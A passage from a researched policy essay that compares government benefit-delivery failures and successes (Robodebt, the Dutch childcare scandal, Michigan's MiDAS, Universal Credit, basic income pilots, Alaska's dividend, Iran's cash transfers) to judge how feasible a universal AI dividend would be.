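In 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefit policy, warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, officials told ministers the plan would need new legislation. Within weeks, the proposal for Cabinet said no new legislation was needed and no longer mentioned averaging.

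Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, cancelled a number of debts that people had challenged, finding that income averaging alone could not prove them. The department followed the tribunal's directions in each case but went on averaging everyone else's income. This was easier because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, reported that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available, but officials had concealed critical information from the investigation. In August 2018 outside solicitors drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the government never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts based only on averaged income in November 2019, after two people had taken cases to the Federal Court and its most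 senior legal adviser had rejected the method.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also knew of several people who had died by suicide after receiving debts. In the Federal Court judgment on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. In 2020 it agreed to refund what people had paid and cancel the rest.

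The scheme also lost money. In the Department of Social Services' *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, a government minister, quoting the Royal Commission, put the cost of running the scheme and winding it back at A$971 million and the net cost at A$565 million. This implies savings of about A$406 million before those costs, compared with the A$1.1 billion promised in the original proposal.

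A first settlement, approved in 2021, added about A$112 million to the refunds, or roughly A$300 per person. Documents disclosed at the Royal Commission suggested officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared whether it was, so two claimants sought to reopen the case. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation, with up to A$60 million for administration and A$13.5 million for legal costs. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered for a share.

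### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare and receive a benefit that covers much of the cost. The benefits agency, formerly part of the tax administration, pays it monthly as an advance, based on the family's expected income and hours of care. After the year ends, it works out the correct amount and reclaims any excess.

From 2013 the agency used a computer model to give applications a risk score. Developers had trained the model on earlier applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials manually checked the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty International reported in 2021 that they were not told why an application had scored highly.

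The agency used the model to choose some of the people to investigate, but the rule for recovering money caused most of the financial damage. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the cost, the agency often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €9,000 of it, and the parents could document €2,500 of their own €3,000 share. A proportionate rule would have allowed 75% of the €11,500 they could prove, or €8,625, so the parents would have had to repay €375 instead of the full €9,000. The agency also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which usually denied them an affordable repayment plan.

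The agency also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, which meant that many families got into trouble without a high score from the model. A better model would have sent fewer innocent families for checking, but parents with missing paperwork would still have faced enormous debts.

The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the agency, advised that it had acted wrongly in one group investigation and should compensate the parents, but managers did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the next month. Palmen later became the junior minister in charge of the compensation and sent parliament the progress report for the end of 2025 (Palmen, 2026).

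The compensation scheme has been slow and expensive. The figures below come from the government's answers to members of parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026).

| Dutch compensation scheme | Position at the end of 2025 or in early 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Parents with a decision after full assessment | Nearly 70,000 |
| Parents recognised as victims | 43,753 |
| Spent by the end of 2025 | About €6.9 billion |
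| Expected maximum for the whole operation | €11.6 billion |
| Average compensation after full assessment | About €40,400 |
| Objections still open | 8,703 |
| Parents seeking compensation for further losses | Nearly 20,000, with about 3,300 claims completed |
| Target for financial compensation | End of 2027 |

Compensation payments made up about €1.7 billion of the €6.9 billion. The government also paid off or cancelled parents' debts, funded help from local councils and ran schemes for children and former partners.

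The government first used a quick check to pay victims €30,000 without waiting for a full assessment. At this stage it rejected 14,805 parents whom the full assessment later recognised as victims, about a third of all recognised victims. Parents also went to court over delays, and judges set the compensation office 17,937 deadlines for deciding cases. The office missed 14,083 of them (79%), even though its staff had grown from 420 in January 2021 to 2,320 in January 2025.

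### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency cut hundreds of jobs around the same time. MiDAS compared claimants' reports with employers' reports, and could search several years of old claims.

Employers reported wages quarterly, but unemployment benefits depend on weekly earnings. MiDAS could spread a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and was then laid off would appear to have earned $500 a week while claiming benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began two years later, made the same error with annual income.

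When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the person had intentionally given false information. Claimants had 10 days to reply. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using once their benefits ended. If nobody answered, the system could issue a finding of fraud with no human involvement. The state then demanded the benefit back with a penalty of four times the amount, so a disputed $2,000 became a debt of $10,000 before interest. It could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

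A review of 22,427 fully automated findings concluded that 93% did not involve fraud. A federal appeals court attributed that figure to the state's Auditor General, although the agency had presented the review as its own. A larger review in 2017 found that 85% of about 40,000 automated findings were wrong, as were 44% of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how much the staff helped. But the 44% error rate suggests that a quick human check is a weak safeguard when the official starts from the computer's accusation.

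The appeal process caught few of these errors early on, because people who never saw the questionnaire often didn't learn of the finding until after the appeal deadline. Some found out when the state took their tax refund. Michigan stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, repaid about $21 million after the reviews, and agreed to a further $20 million settlement in 2022.

### Universal Credit in Britain

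Universal Credit replaces six benefits and tax credits with one monthly payment. Unlike Robodebt and MiDAS, it exists mainly to pay people. It had political backing and a large budget, so its delays are better evidence of administrative capacity.

| Universal Credit | Original plan | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New claims across the country | From October 2013 | Available everywhere from December 2018 |
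| Existing claimants moved over | By October 2017 | Final moves scheduled for March 2026 |

The UK's National Audit Office reported in 2013 that the Universal Credit programme had been badly managed and governed, and that the Department for Work and Pensions had already written off software worth tens of millions of pounds. The department restarted much of the work with a new design. In 2018 the audit office put the running cost at £699 per claim, against a long-term target of £173, and concluded that there was no practical alternative to continuing.

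Universal Credit calculates payments from what households report about rent, children, savings and health, and from the payroll data that employers send to HMRC. Every month it adds up a household's earnings and reduces the payment as they rise. This avoids spreading a yearly total over periods when a person had no work, but it created a timing problem. A worker whose monthly payday fell on a weekend could be paid a day or two early and so receive two wages in one assessment period and none in the next. The system treated this as a doubling of income and cut the benefit. The Department for Work and Pensions knew about the problem but argued that changing an automated system would be expensive. In June 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the department's refusal to fix it was irrational, and the government changed the rules that November.

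New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment because the system assesses a full month's circumstances and then takes up to a week to pay. Until 2018 most people waited six weeks, because the rules excluded the first seven days. Claimants can ask for an advance, but it is a loan that the department recovers from later payments. Administrative delays added to the planned wait. The department paid only 55% of new claims in full and on time in January 2017, rising to about 90% by early 2020.

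About 950,000 people applied for Universal Credit in the second half of March 2020, early in the pandemic, compared with roughly 100,000 in a normal fortnight. Online queues for identity checks grew very long and phone lines jammed. The department moved about 10,000 staff to new claims and relaxed the identity checks. It still paid around nine in ten new claimants in full and on time, while many people who had lost jobs in American states waited months for payment. Overpayments rose from 9.4% of Universal Credit spending in 2019–20 to 14.5% the following year, partly because officials had accepted claims with less evidence.

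The new software could also be changed quickly. On 20 March 2020 the government announced an extra £20 a week for people on Universal Credit, and the higher rate began 17 days later, on 6 April. The government also raised working tax credit, one of the payments that Universal Credit was replacing, but people on the older out-of-work benefits did not get the increase. Ministers said that the computer systems for those benefits would have taken months to change, though cost was probably also a reason.

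By 2026 Universal Credit was paying more than 8 million people, and the transfer from the old benefits had reached its final stage. The department required people to make a new claim rather than transferring them automatically. Its letters gave them about three months to claim before they lost their existing payments. In the first large groups, about a fifth of households on tax credits did not claim. Some were probably due little or nothing under the new rules. But the state already had these households' names, addresses and bank details, so the quality of its records had little to do with why the others lost their payments.

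### Incapacity and intent

These cases may show that states can't build complicated benefit systems quickly, in which case a rushed programme to share AI-generated wealth would repeat the same failures. Alternatively, the harm may have come from unlawful rules, aggressive debt recovery and hostility towards claimants, and a payment to everyone would avoid most of it.

Universal Credit is the best evidence that governments lack administrative capacity. Successive governments wanted it to work, and it still ran more than eight years behind its original timetable. Robodebt adds some support, because its online system was so poor that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff. Nobody had tested the screens on claimants, and the system sometimes deleted declared income or counted the same earnings twice when an employer's name didn't match.

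But the same states had little difficulty sending money to people they knew about. The Dutch benefits agency has for years paid more than 99.9% of its benefits on time each month (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). It serves more than 6 million households and expected to pay out about €22 billion in 2026 (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The Australian government returned most of the Robodebt money within months of deciding to refund it.

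In the Dutch case, better administration mostly wouldn't have prevented the harm if the rules had stayed the same. A faster and more accurate agency would still have demanded €9,000 because of a missing €500. In Australia, flawless software would have calculated the same unlawful averages. With the old rules and the same staff, the department would have continued to review about 20,000 files a year and collected less money, and hundreds of thousands of people would never have received a debt.

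Some of the Australian conduct was deliberate. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* covers six people referred by the Royal Commission. The anti-corruption commission found that one had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the Cabinet submission, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It did not refer either of them for prosecution, because too little of the evidence was admissible in court. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* notes that the six included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed, but the anti-corruption commission made no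 finding of corruption against him.

The evidence of intent is weaker in the Dutch case. Officials ignored a warning and treated parents harshly, but for years the country's highest administrative court agreed with their reading of the law. The result is better described as "hostile policy" than as a plan to break the law.

The two explanations also overlap. In Australia, the government set a savings target that its staff could not have met by investigating cases properly, so officials made up the shortfall by relying on an assumption about income and shifting the burden of proof to claimants. Michigan replaced staff with software that could generate accusations faster than anyone could check them. Both governments were short of capacity and chose to do the work badly rather than do less of it. A government under pressure to replace the wages of millions of people would face a similar temptation.

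On balance, intent and bad rules explain most of the harm in Australia and the Netherlands, while lack of administrative capacity explains most of Universal Credit's delay. Both kinds of failure contributed substantially in Michigan. Universal Credit has to combine rent, savings, health and monthly earnings for millions of different households, so its history is a poor guide to how long a flat payment would take to introduce, though it is more relevant to a benefit that replaces a share of lost wages.

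### Faults that a universal payment would keep

A flat payment to every resident would remove the calculations that caused the worst errors, because officials would not need to know anyone's weekly earnings, but many of the other faults would remain.

| | Would disappear | Could recur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robodebt | Averaged income and the debts based on it | Letters to old addresses, no phone number, tribunal rulings that change nothing |
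| Dutch childcare benefit | Proof of childcare costs, yearly settlement | Biased fraud checks, slow decisions on objections |
| MiDAS | Fraud findings based on wages | Notices in unused online accounts, too few staff to review cases |
| Universal Credit | Monthly earnings calculation, the wait needed to measure a month's income | Overloaded identity checks, people who don't answer a request to claim |

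Even without an income test, the government would still have to recover some payments. Officials would find payments to people who had died, moved abroad or registered twice, and a careless match between two registers could wrongly place a living resident in any of these groups. The government might also tax the payment back from the better-off. That would be safer than Robodebt if the tax used yearly income, because employers' yearly totals would cover the same period as the tax. A hostile government could still use identity or residence checks to exclude people it didn't want to pay.

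Much of the advice from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme would therefore apply to a universal payment. The commission recommended a clear path for challenging automated decisions, publication of the rules and algorithms behind them, and more face-to-face help for vulnerable people. It also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. Finally, it called for the tribunal's first-level social security rulings to be published and shown to senior officials when they raise important legal points. These last changes address why Australians could keep winning individual cases without ending the scheme.

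Recourse on this scale needs a lot of staff. If 1% of payments to 50 million people went wrong, 500,000 people would need help, about seven times as many as went through full assessment in the Netherlands. Each case should be much easier, because officials would already know the amount owed and would not have to reconstruct years of debt and lost income. But staff would still have to answer the phone, confirm the caller's identity and find out where the money had gone. Even the Dutch compensation office, which had plenty of money and a short list of claimants, missed the legal deadline for paying about 3% of the penalties it owed for late decisions, in cases where it had no current bank account number for a parent and couldn't reach them.

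The Australian settlement gives a rough idea of how much faster flat amounts are. Eligible people can choose a fixed payment or have their losses assessed individually. Those who had repaid an unlawful debt can get A$1,750 without evidence of loss. People who had not repaid one, or who owed at least as much as the government had collected, can get A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, gives October 2026 to March 2027 as the expected period for fixed payments and mid-2028 as the expected start of individually assessed ones.

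Even the fixed payments will miss many people. One objector told the court that claimants had to register this time, although they had not needed to for the 2021 settlement. Roughly 125,000 people registered, equal to at most 29% of those from whom the government had unlawfully claimed money. Some of the others may have died or wanted nothing more to do with the matter. But the government could have enrolled people automatically, using the same records it had used to send them debts.

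## What basic income trials show about delivery

In basic income trials, organisers in many countries have given people regular cash with few or no conditions. Most organisers wanted to learn how the money affects recipients, such as whether they work less or feel better, rather than whether a state could deliver it to a whole population. The evidence on delivery comes mainly from the problems organisers had setting up the trials.

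The trials are also small. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts 122 American pilots that began between 2017 and 2025. Together they paid 40,921 people. The first round of American stimulus involved about 4,100 times as many payments. The pilots gave recipients a combined $481 million, which excludes the cost of delivering the money.

Five trials have left useful accounts of how people got their money.

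| Trial | People paid | Payment | Length | Where the names came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed adults | €560 a month | 2 years | The benefits agency's own records |
| Kenya, from 2016 | About 5,000 villagers in the longest version | About $22.50 a month | 12 years | Charity staff enrolling people in their villages |
| Stockton, California, 2019–2021 | 125 residents | $500 a month | 2 years, planned as 18 months | Random selection of residents |
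| OpenResearch, Illinois and Texas, 2020–2023 | 1,000 adults, mostly on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years | Volunteers who answered letters and advertisements |
| Ontario, 2017–2019 | 4,000 people on low incomes | Up to C$16,989 a year, less half of earnings | Planned as 3 years, cancelled after one | Open applications |

An NPR report on the Kenyan trial, carried by Michigan Public (2023), puts the payment at the equivalent of about $50 a month, a figure probably adjusted for lower prices in Kenya.

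### What the money did

Kela, Finland's national benefits agency, ran a basic income trial and reported the results in *Basic income experiment* (2020). Recipients were no more likely than the comparison group to find work in the first year, and only slightly more likely in the second. The second-year result is hard to interpret because the government tightened the rules for unemployment benefit in 2018, which affected the two groups differently. Recipients who answered a survey reported less mental strain and more satisfaction with their lives.

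*Universal Basic Income* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that Kenyan communities receiving a basic income gained more businesses, with higher revenues. People did not work less overall, but some moved from wage jobs to self-employment.

The Stockton Economic Empowerment Demonstration (SEED) reported that the share of recipients in full-time work rose from 28% to 40% in a year, while the control group's share rose from 32% to 37%. The recipients' increase was 7 percentage points larger, which is only about nine people in a group of 125.

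The OpenResearch study paid much more and measured the effects more precisely. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the study's 1,000 recipients with 2,000 people who got $50 a month. The larger payment reduced the share of people in the labour market by 4.1 percentage points, and recipients worked one to two hours less a week. Their leisure time increased more than any other use of time. They reported higher wellbeing in the first year, but the difference then disappeared.

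Many American trials have found no clear effect on employment. Across 30 randomised pilots with published employment results, Corinth and Mayhew found an average increase of 0.8 percentage points, with results ranging from a fall of 18.9 points to a rise of 20 points. Half of these pilots paid 151 people or fewer, so chance could produce large differences in either direction. In the four pilots with at least 500 recipients, employment fell by an average of 3.2 points. The OpenResearch study also found few significant effects on health and no improvement in the quality of people's jobs.

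These null results don't show that delivery failed. OpenResearch's recipients got the money and spent most of it, which is the main thing a payment meant to replace lost wages has to achieve. The employment results may also be a poor guide to a world in which AI has displaced many workers, as Corinth and Mayhew acknowledge.

### Finding and paying people

Finland's trial comes closest to the way a government would normally pay people. Kela drew 2,000 names at random from people aged 25 to 58 who were receiving basic unemployment benefits in November 2016. It already had their bank details, and it adapted its existing software for paying unemployment benefits. Participants did not have to claim the money and could not refuse to take part.

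Finland's basic income trial took much longer to prepare than the official dates suggest. Parliament passed the law on 20 December 2016, the president signed it on 29 December, and the trial began three days later. But planning had started in October 2015, according to Kangas in *Making of the Finnish basic income experiment*. The government wanted the final design by mid-November 2016, six weeks before the start, a timetable that Kangas calls "completely unrealistic". Staff therefore began practical work in the spring of 2016, before politicians had approved the design. Measuring time to coverage from the passage of the law would leave out more than half a year of preparation.

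Administrative limits also restricted what Finland could test. The planners wanted a nationwide sample that included low earners and self-employed people, with different payment levels and tax rates. The minister in charge narrowed the sample to people on Kela's basic unemployment benefits because the agency had their details in one place. Separate funds paid earnings-related unemployment benefits, and including their members would have taken too long. The tax administration, which was preparing to reform its own registers, withdrew because it lacked the resources to help design a new tax model.

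The planners also ruled out a negative income tax, a payment that shrinks as a person's income rises. It would have required monthly income records like those Britain used for its furlough scheme, and Finland had no such register until 2019. Without one, they would have had to trust what people said they earned.

In Kenya, GiveDirectly, the charity that later funded Togo's rural payments, enrolled people in their villages and paid them by mobile money. It aimed to pay everyone in each chosen village, so staff did not have to work out who was poor. *12-year study looks at effects of universal basic income* (Linke, 2018) reported a plan to transfer $25 million to more than 21,000 people, including those on shorter versions of the programme. Enrolling a whole village is a useful test of universal payment, but GiveDirectly could choose the villages and send staff to them. A government would also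 have to reach people who had moved away or had no fixed home.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, founded the non-profit OpenResearch, and The 19th (2024) reports that he and OpenAI provided more than $24 million. OpenResearch had to find its own participants. It recruited about 87% of them through letters sent to addresses from a commercial data company. The letters invited people to join a programme paying "$50 or more" a month. Organisers offered some people up to $20 for filling in a first survey, and sent up to four reminders to those who hadn't replied. Another 12% of participants came through an app for checking food stamp balances, and the rest through social media.

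Enrolling 3,000 people took a year, from October 2019 to October 2020. Some of the wait was deliberate, because the researchers wanted several months of data before they held a lottery for the larger payment. The pandemic also forced staff to switch from in-person to phone enrollment. The timeline is therefore a poor estimate of how fast a government could work, but it does show how much effort it can take to enroll volunteers when no existing register is suitable.

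When they enrolled, 348 of the 3,000 participants, or nearly 12%, had no bank account. The organisers set up online accounts for them, and gave reloadable debit cards to a few people who did not pass the bank's identity check.

Ontario's trial had more trouble than the others, despite the provincial government's backing. The Government of Ontario reports that it promised a trial in its March 2016 budget, announced the details in April 2017 and finished enrolling people in April 2018. An opinion article in Maclean's describes what went wrong. The finance ministry could not take charge of the project, so it went to the ministry responsible for social assistance. Privacy rules then prevented the organisers from using that ministry's own records to find participants. Tax records would have missed the many eligible people who did not file returns. In the two main sites, the organisers had to send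 letters to the general population and wait for applications, but this approach failed.

A new government cancelled Ontario's trial on 31 July 2018 and set the last payment for March 2019. In CHAT News Today's *Ontario’s basic income pilot project ‘failing,’ says Tory government*, the minister responsible pointed to the enrolment problems and said more than a quarter of participants had dropped out or otherwise been lost. The figure deserves some caution because the minister was defending an unpopular decision. The cancellation was political, since the province had finished enrolling people and was paying them. According to the Hamilton Roundtable for Poverty Reduction's *Bringing basic income back into focus* (2026), the cancellation was a catastrophe for participants whose lives had begun to stabilise.

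Researchers can lose touch with people even while paying them. In the American pilots that Corinth and Mayhew could check, 37% of participants on average dropped out of data collection. In the largest, which paid 3,202 people in Los Angeles, 55% of recipients and control group members combined dropped out. They missed surveys but not necessarily payments, so these rates don't directly measure coverage. They do suggest that some people could lose their payments if they had to confirm their details regularly to keep them.

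To keep people in its study, OpenResearch paid them for each survey, asked them for the contact details of two other people, and followed up with calls, texts and postcards that looked handwritten. Near the end of the study, 96% of participants were still taking part in the main survey. A benefits agency could do some of this for people who stop responding, but it would need a large staff to do it for millions of them.

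### Clashes with existing benefits

People on low incomes often receive benefits that fall as their income rises, so a new payment can reduce those benefits. Suppose a family's housing and food benefits each fall by 30 cents for every extra dollar it receives. A payment of $500 a month would leave the family only $200 better off, while the other programmes would save $300. If the payment also takes its income over the limit for free health insurance, the family could end up worse off.

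Finland avoided losses by having Kela deduct €560 from certain benefits and pay people any remaining entitlement on top of the basic income. Someone with €960 in existing benefits, for example, would receive the €560 basic income and another €400. But about 40% of recipients had unemployment benefits above €560, and had to apply for the extra amount and meet its conditions. They still faced much of the paperwork that a basic income is supposed to remove. The arrangement also depended on Kela being able to see and adjust the other benefits, which would be much harder in a country where many agencies pay them.

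The Stockton organisers agreed with the county benefits agency to protect recipients' existing support. They also set up a "hold harmless" fund to reimburse anyone who lost benefits because of the trial, according to Results for America. The fund gave people some recourse without a change in the law. This is practical for 125 people whom staff can talk to individually, but for a whole country the fund would become another benefits system, with its own claims and disputed calculations.

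OpenResearch used waivers to keep its payments from counting against certain benefits. Illinois passed a law protecting food stamps, cash assistance, childcare support, Medicaid and help with energy bills. In Texas, only Medicaid and energy assistance were protected. The same $1,000 could therefore affect a family's other support differently in the two states.

Even the Illinois law could not resolve every conflict between the trial payments and existing benefits. So that people would not lose important benefits, the organisers in both states excluded anyone who received federal disability insurance or lived in publicly subsidised housing. They also excluded households that received Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people on low incomes who are old or disabled. This protected those people but removed some of the hardest cases from the trial, which a universal payment would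 have to include.

A national government can change benefit rules in ways that a charity or city cannot. The American stimulus payments avoided much of the problem because they were legally tax credits, which federal benefit programmes had to ignore for a year. For a permanent payment, the government would have to decide which benefits the payment replaces and which ones recipients keep in full. It would also need to tell the agencies about these decisions before the first payment, or their computers might count the money as income and automatically cut people's benefits.

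### Ireland's move to a standing scheme

Ireland's basic income for artists is a rare case of a trial becoming a standing scheme. In 2022 the government opened applications for a pilot that paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists drawn at random from eligible applicants. Hot Press reported that an outside cost-benefit study estimated that society got back €1.39 for every euro spent. In February 2026 the government announced a successor with the same weekly amount and number of places.

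Artists in the pilot did not move over automatically. Abrams (2026) reported in *Ireland announces long-term income support for artists* that they faced months of waiting and uncertainty about whether they would qualify. Applications opened in April and closed in May, and the government promised to begin payments before the end of the year. Continuing to pay the original 2,000 participants would have been quicker, but it would have shut out everyone else who wanted one of the limited places.

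The new scheme still involves most of the administrative work of an ordinary grant. Applicants must upload evidence that they are professional artists, which the government may share with arts organisations to verify. Pavee Point's *Basic Income for the Arts (BIA) scheme 2026-2029*, a notice from an Irish Traveller and Roma organisation, says that applicants need an email address and can apply only online. Successful applicants must register as self-employed and file a tax return every year, according to Visual Artists Ireland.

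Ireland's scheme is permanent, but each artist receives the payment for only three years, followed by a three-month taper. IrishCentral reports that artists must then sit out the next three-year round. The Irish case shows that a pilot can win lasting political support. It provides much less evidence about expanding one, because the government has not increased the number of people it pays.

### Whether pilots say anything about paying a nation

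The philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist (2024) argues in *Possibilities and Pitfalls of UBI Experiments* that these trials can't test a basic income the way a vaccine trial tests a vaccine. Employers may not change anything when one worker gets extra money, but they might have to raise wages if 100 million workers did. Even a trial that pays everyone in one town could provide little evidence about national wages. A child whose family escapes poverty for three years may also do less well than one who grows up in a country without poverty.

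Widerquist (2024), in *Problems with Pilot Projects*, also warns of a "streetlight effect", in which people concentrate on what is easiest to measure. Researchers can easily compare how many hours two groups work, so debates about basic income give that comparison more weight than it deserves. Widerquist writes about markets, communities and long-term effects, not enrolment or payment, but a similar objection about delivery is at least as strong.

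If somebody ignores a letter from a trial, the organisers can enrol somebody else, but a government has to find the person who didn't reply. Trials can also limit recruitment to match their staff and budget, so they never face the rush that overwhelmed American unemployment offices in 2020. Trial staff can solve problems individually, but if 12% of people in a programme for 10 million had no bank account, officials would need to arrange about 1.2 million accounts or cards.

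Brazil's state bank opened far more accounts during the pandemic than basic income trials have, but it used an app built for mass enrolment. A government may therefore need a different system from a trial's, not just more staff to do the same work.

Defenders of trials can reply that finding administrative faults is much cheaper with a few thousand people than with a whole country. Finland's planners learned that they lacked monthly income data and that the tax administration could not spare staff. Ontario learned that its ministries could not use their own records to find participants. OpenResearch learned how many participants lacked a bank account and which benefits would conflict with the payments. Finland spent €20 million on its trial, plus a planning budget of €150,000, which is less than Britain wrote off on unusable software for Universal Credit.

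This reply is partly convincing, but officials have to act on what they learn. Australia expanded Robodebt without properly evaluating its pilot. Ontario cancelled its trial soon after enrolment ended, so it could not try again with better access to records. Some faults, such as jammed phone lines and organised fraud, also appear only at scale, and a successful small trial could make officials overconfident about them.

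Basic income trials can reveal missing records, bank access problems and conflicting benefit rules before a national launch. They have not shown how quickly a government could pay a whole population, or what share of it the payments would reach. The pandemic payments are far better evidence on both points. Finland's trial is consistent with the pandemic evidence on paying people already on file, but it did not test how to find anyone else.

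A trial could test how quickly money reaches people. Mendelson's *Lessons from Ontario's Basic Income Pilot* proposes automatically enrolling a whole community and letting people opt out. The organisers could then count how many residents had received the money after a week, a month and six months, and investigate why the others had not. Togo's small trial in Soudou was close to this, although people had to claim the money by phone. The payments would not need to be large enough to live on. A single payment of €50 to each resident of a town of 100,000 would cost €5 million before staff costs, a quarter of what Finland set aside for its trial.

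## Permanent payments to whole populations

A few governments pay nearly everyone, and some have done it for decades. Their programmes are the closest precedents for an AI dividend.

### Alaska's yearly dividend

Alaska saves part of its oil income in the Permanent Fund, which was worth more than $86 billion in September 2025. Residents have received a yearly dividend since 1982, as Stone (2025) reported in *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*. Children get the same amount as adults, and there is no income test.

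Everyone has to apply again each year. The state can't simply reuse last year's list, because some people on it will have moved away. To qualify, people must have lived in Alaska for all of the previous calendar year and intend to stay, and the rules limit how long they can spend outside the state. People sentenced or imprisoned for a felony in that year don't qualify.

Applications for Alaska's 2026 dividend opened on 1 January and closed on 31 March. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division warned in *2026 PFD Filing Season* (2026) that it would deny late applications and that it was short of staff to process documents. According to Newsroom America's *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026), the first payments were due on 1 October, 273 days after applications opened, and went to people who had applied online, asked for direct deposit and been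 approved by 18 September. People who filed on paper or wanted a cheque had to wait until 22 October.

Much of that wait is a choice. In 2020 the state paid the dividend from 1 July, three months early, because of the pandemic.

The Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* gives the number of people paid and the size of each dividend.

| Year | People paid | Share of the population | Dividend |
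| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 630,937 | 87% | $992 |
| 2021 | 636,895 | 87% | $1,114 |
| 2022 | 625,912 | 85% | $3,284 |
| 2023 | 624,354 | 85% | $1,312 |
| 2024 | 624,489 | 84% | $1,702 |

The share of the whole population paid is lower than the share of entitled people paid, because newcomers and others who fail the residence test are not entitled to the money. In 2024 about 90% of the population applied, and the state paid 94% of applicants. The table doesn't show how many of the 75,000 people who never applied would have qualified, so the exclusion error is unknown.

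The number of people paid varied by about 2% over these five years, while the dividend more than tripled and then fell by more than half. Until 2016, a formula based on the fund's earnings set the amount. That year Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, and in 2017 the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend must compete for funding in each year's budget. Since 2018 the state has drawn about 5% of the fund's value a year for dividends and other spending. With the fund at $86 billion, 5% is $4.3 billion, enough to pay every recipient nearly $7,000, but the fund also covers more than half the cost of running the state in an ordinary year.

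Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed a dividend of about $3,900 for 2025. Stone reported that this would have used up more than half of Alaska's main rainy-day fund, and that legislators approved $1,000 instead. The Juneau Empire explained in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025) that legislators usually approve a total sum, which the state divides among the recipients, but that year they set the individual amount. The newspaper also noted that since 2020 they had approved larger dividends in election years than in other years. The 2026 dividend fits that pattern if the extra $200 for energy costs is included.

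Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend was $1,000 in 2025, the same as the first payment in 1982, although consumer prices more than tripled in between. KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it’s time to file for your PFD* (2026) describes the 2025 payment as the smallest ever after inflation.

### Iran's transfers before the price rise

For decades Iran sold fuel and bread far below cost. In January 2010 it adopted a law to raise these prices and give part of the proceeds to households. The government had planned to pay only people on lower incomes, and had collected forms on which families reported their finances. When it told families their income group, many objected, and officials dropped the ranking and opened the payment to every citizen.

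The head of each household registered its members and supplied a bank account number. Many people had to open an account first, and banks had to add cash machines and issue cards. In the autumn of 2010 the government deposited the first two months' payments, which people could see in their accounts but not withdraw. It released the deposits on the night in December when prices rose, so people had the money before they first bought petrol at the new basic price, which was four times the old one.

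Iran's cash transfers covered about 80% of the population at launch, roughly 60 million people, and later more than 90%. Foreign residents, including a large Afghan population, faced the higher prices but weren't eligible for the transfers. Each person's payment soon settled at 455,000 rials a month, then about $45. The economists Djavad Salehi-Isfahani and Mohammad Mostafavi-Dehzooei put the transfer at 29% of the median household's income, a far larger share than Alaska's dividend provides to most families there.

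Iran went from passing a law to paying nearly everyone in about 11 months, though it had already been collecting household data for two years. The payments were large enough to matter. This is strong evidence that a state does not have to be rich to pay everyone.

Inflation eroded the value of the payment, which stayed at 455,000 rials while prices rose, in some years by more than 30%. At 30% inflation, a fixed payment loses half its value in just over two and a half years (1.3^2.64 ≈ 2). Banks could still deliver the payment perfectly, but by early 2022 the monthly sum was worth less than $2 at the market exchange rate.

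The transfers also cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in, so the government had to cover the gap from other sources, including the central bank. It could have closed the gap by dropping richer people, but this was hard once everyone was on the list. In 2014 it asked everyone to register again and urged the well-off to give up the money, but only about 2.4 million people, roughly 3% of the population, did so. In 2016 parliament voted to remove about 24 million people, and the government resisted, partly because it said it could not reliably tell who was rich. The government later removed some households, and when it introduced larger payments in May 2022, it left out the richest tenth.

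After paying everyone, Iran tried to exclude better-off people by removing them from the list of recipients rather than through the income tax. This required the same income data that Iran had lacked in 2010.

### Mongolia's promises

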